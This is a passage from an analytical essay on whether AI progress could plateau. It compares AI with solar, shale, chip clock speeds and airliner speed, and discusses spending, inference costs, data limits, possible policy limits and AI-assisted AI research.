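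| Airliner speed | Airlines, and governments for Concorde | Fuel use | Jet engines | Moderate | Performance |
| Sequencing | Research funders and laboratories | Nothing obvious | Parallel machines | Early grants | Cost |
| AI | Investors and customers | Computing power needed | Reasoning training | Small so far | Performance and revenue |

#### Spending

AI depends on spending that can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. According to Astral Codex Ten's essay, the raw computation used to train leading models grew about 3.6-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it by 600 in five years. Some of that growth came from cheaper chips and longer training runs, but companies can't keep lengthening runs indefinitely if they want to release the model. AI Futures Project also expects growth in training computation to slow.

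Concorde is a poor comparison for AI spending at present, because its makers had government money but few customers, while AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025. Shale is closer, because producers could keep paying for new wells as long as the output sold at a good price. But a shale well starts earning soon after drilling, whereas AI companies have to commit money to data centres long before they know what customers will pay for the models.

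#### Rising costs

If AI needed ever more computation to complete each additional hour of human work, rising costs could stop its progress as heat stopped the rise in clock frequency. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that such growth in inference, the computation used to run a model after training, does not explain most of the recent gains. A reader's comment on it suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does.

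The check makes sense because longer tasks are worth more. Suppose a task that takes a person two hours costs $200 in wages or $20 in computing, and a four-hour task costs $400 or $40. The computing cost doubles but is still a tenth of the wages. If the four-hour task instead cost $80 in computing, that share would rise to a fifth, and a few more such increases would remove the AI's cost advantage. Buyers didn't pay more for a chip because it ran hotter, so the comparison with clock frequency fails here unless computing costs rise faster than the value of the work.

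#### Substitutes

AI has already kept improving after one source of progress stalled. Model loss at OpenAI barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. This resembles the switch to CMOS circuits, which revived growth in clock frequency until CMOS reached its own limit and had no replacement.

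A shortage of good training data is a plausible next limit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. They say the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if text written by AI can't usefully extend the supply of data.

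They have no particular reason to expect that, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones, for which careful data selection may matter less. For now the data limit is like the chip industry's "red bricks", a real obstacle that companies may still get around. But nobody can measure how much useful text remains to be generated, whereas engineers can measure the thickness of an insulator.

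#### Policy

Solar forecasts went wrong partly because governments kept adding support. For AI, a new policy might instead slow progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures partly to encourage AI companies to agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) supports shared measures but warns that a limit on loss alone would miss reinforcement learning.

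If companies or governments adopted such limits, AI could slow down for reasons that studies of data or chips would not reveal. The closest precedent is China's solar pricing reform, which forecasters could read about before installations fell. The ban on supersonic flight over land is a weaker precedent because Concorde would have been expensive to run anyway. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown, such as Lifland and colleagues', are projections in the same sense as the IEA's. They could prove too high even if they are right about the technology.

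#### Capability and deployment

The solar and shale cases concern how much people built or pumped, so they bear more directly on AI revenue or data centres than on what models can do. Clock frequency and airliner speed are closer to AI capability, but both are measured in physical units. When processors stayed below 4 GHz, the plateau could not be a measurement error. METR's time horizon is a statistical estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so a plateau could come from the test tasks instead of the AI.

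Measures of AI progress can also diverge for years, as transistor counts and clock frequency did. Someone who followed only OpenAI's loss would have thought in 2025 that progress had nearly stopped, even though Epoch AI found faster gains in other measures.

#### AI that helps to develop AI

AI now does a substantial part of the research on its successors. Among the older cases, only chips had something similar, because engineers used computers to design them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop AI's contribution from speeding up progress further.

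The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic's doubled pace in late 2025 could instead be a one-time gain from reasoning training, which OpenAI had already seen. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning training had just arrived and coding agents were too weak to be the cause. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's pace should now hold steady at the higher rate. If AI research assistance is the cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, and none of the older cases shows how long that could last.
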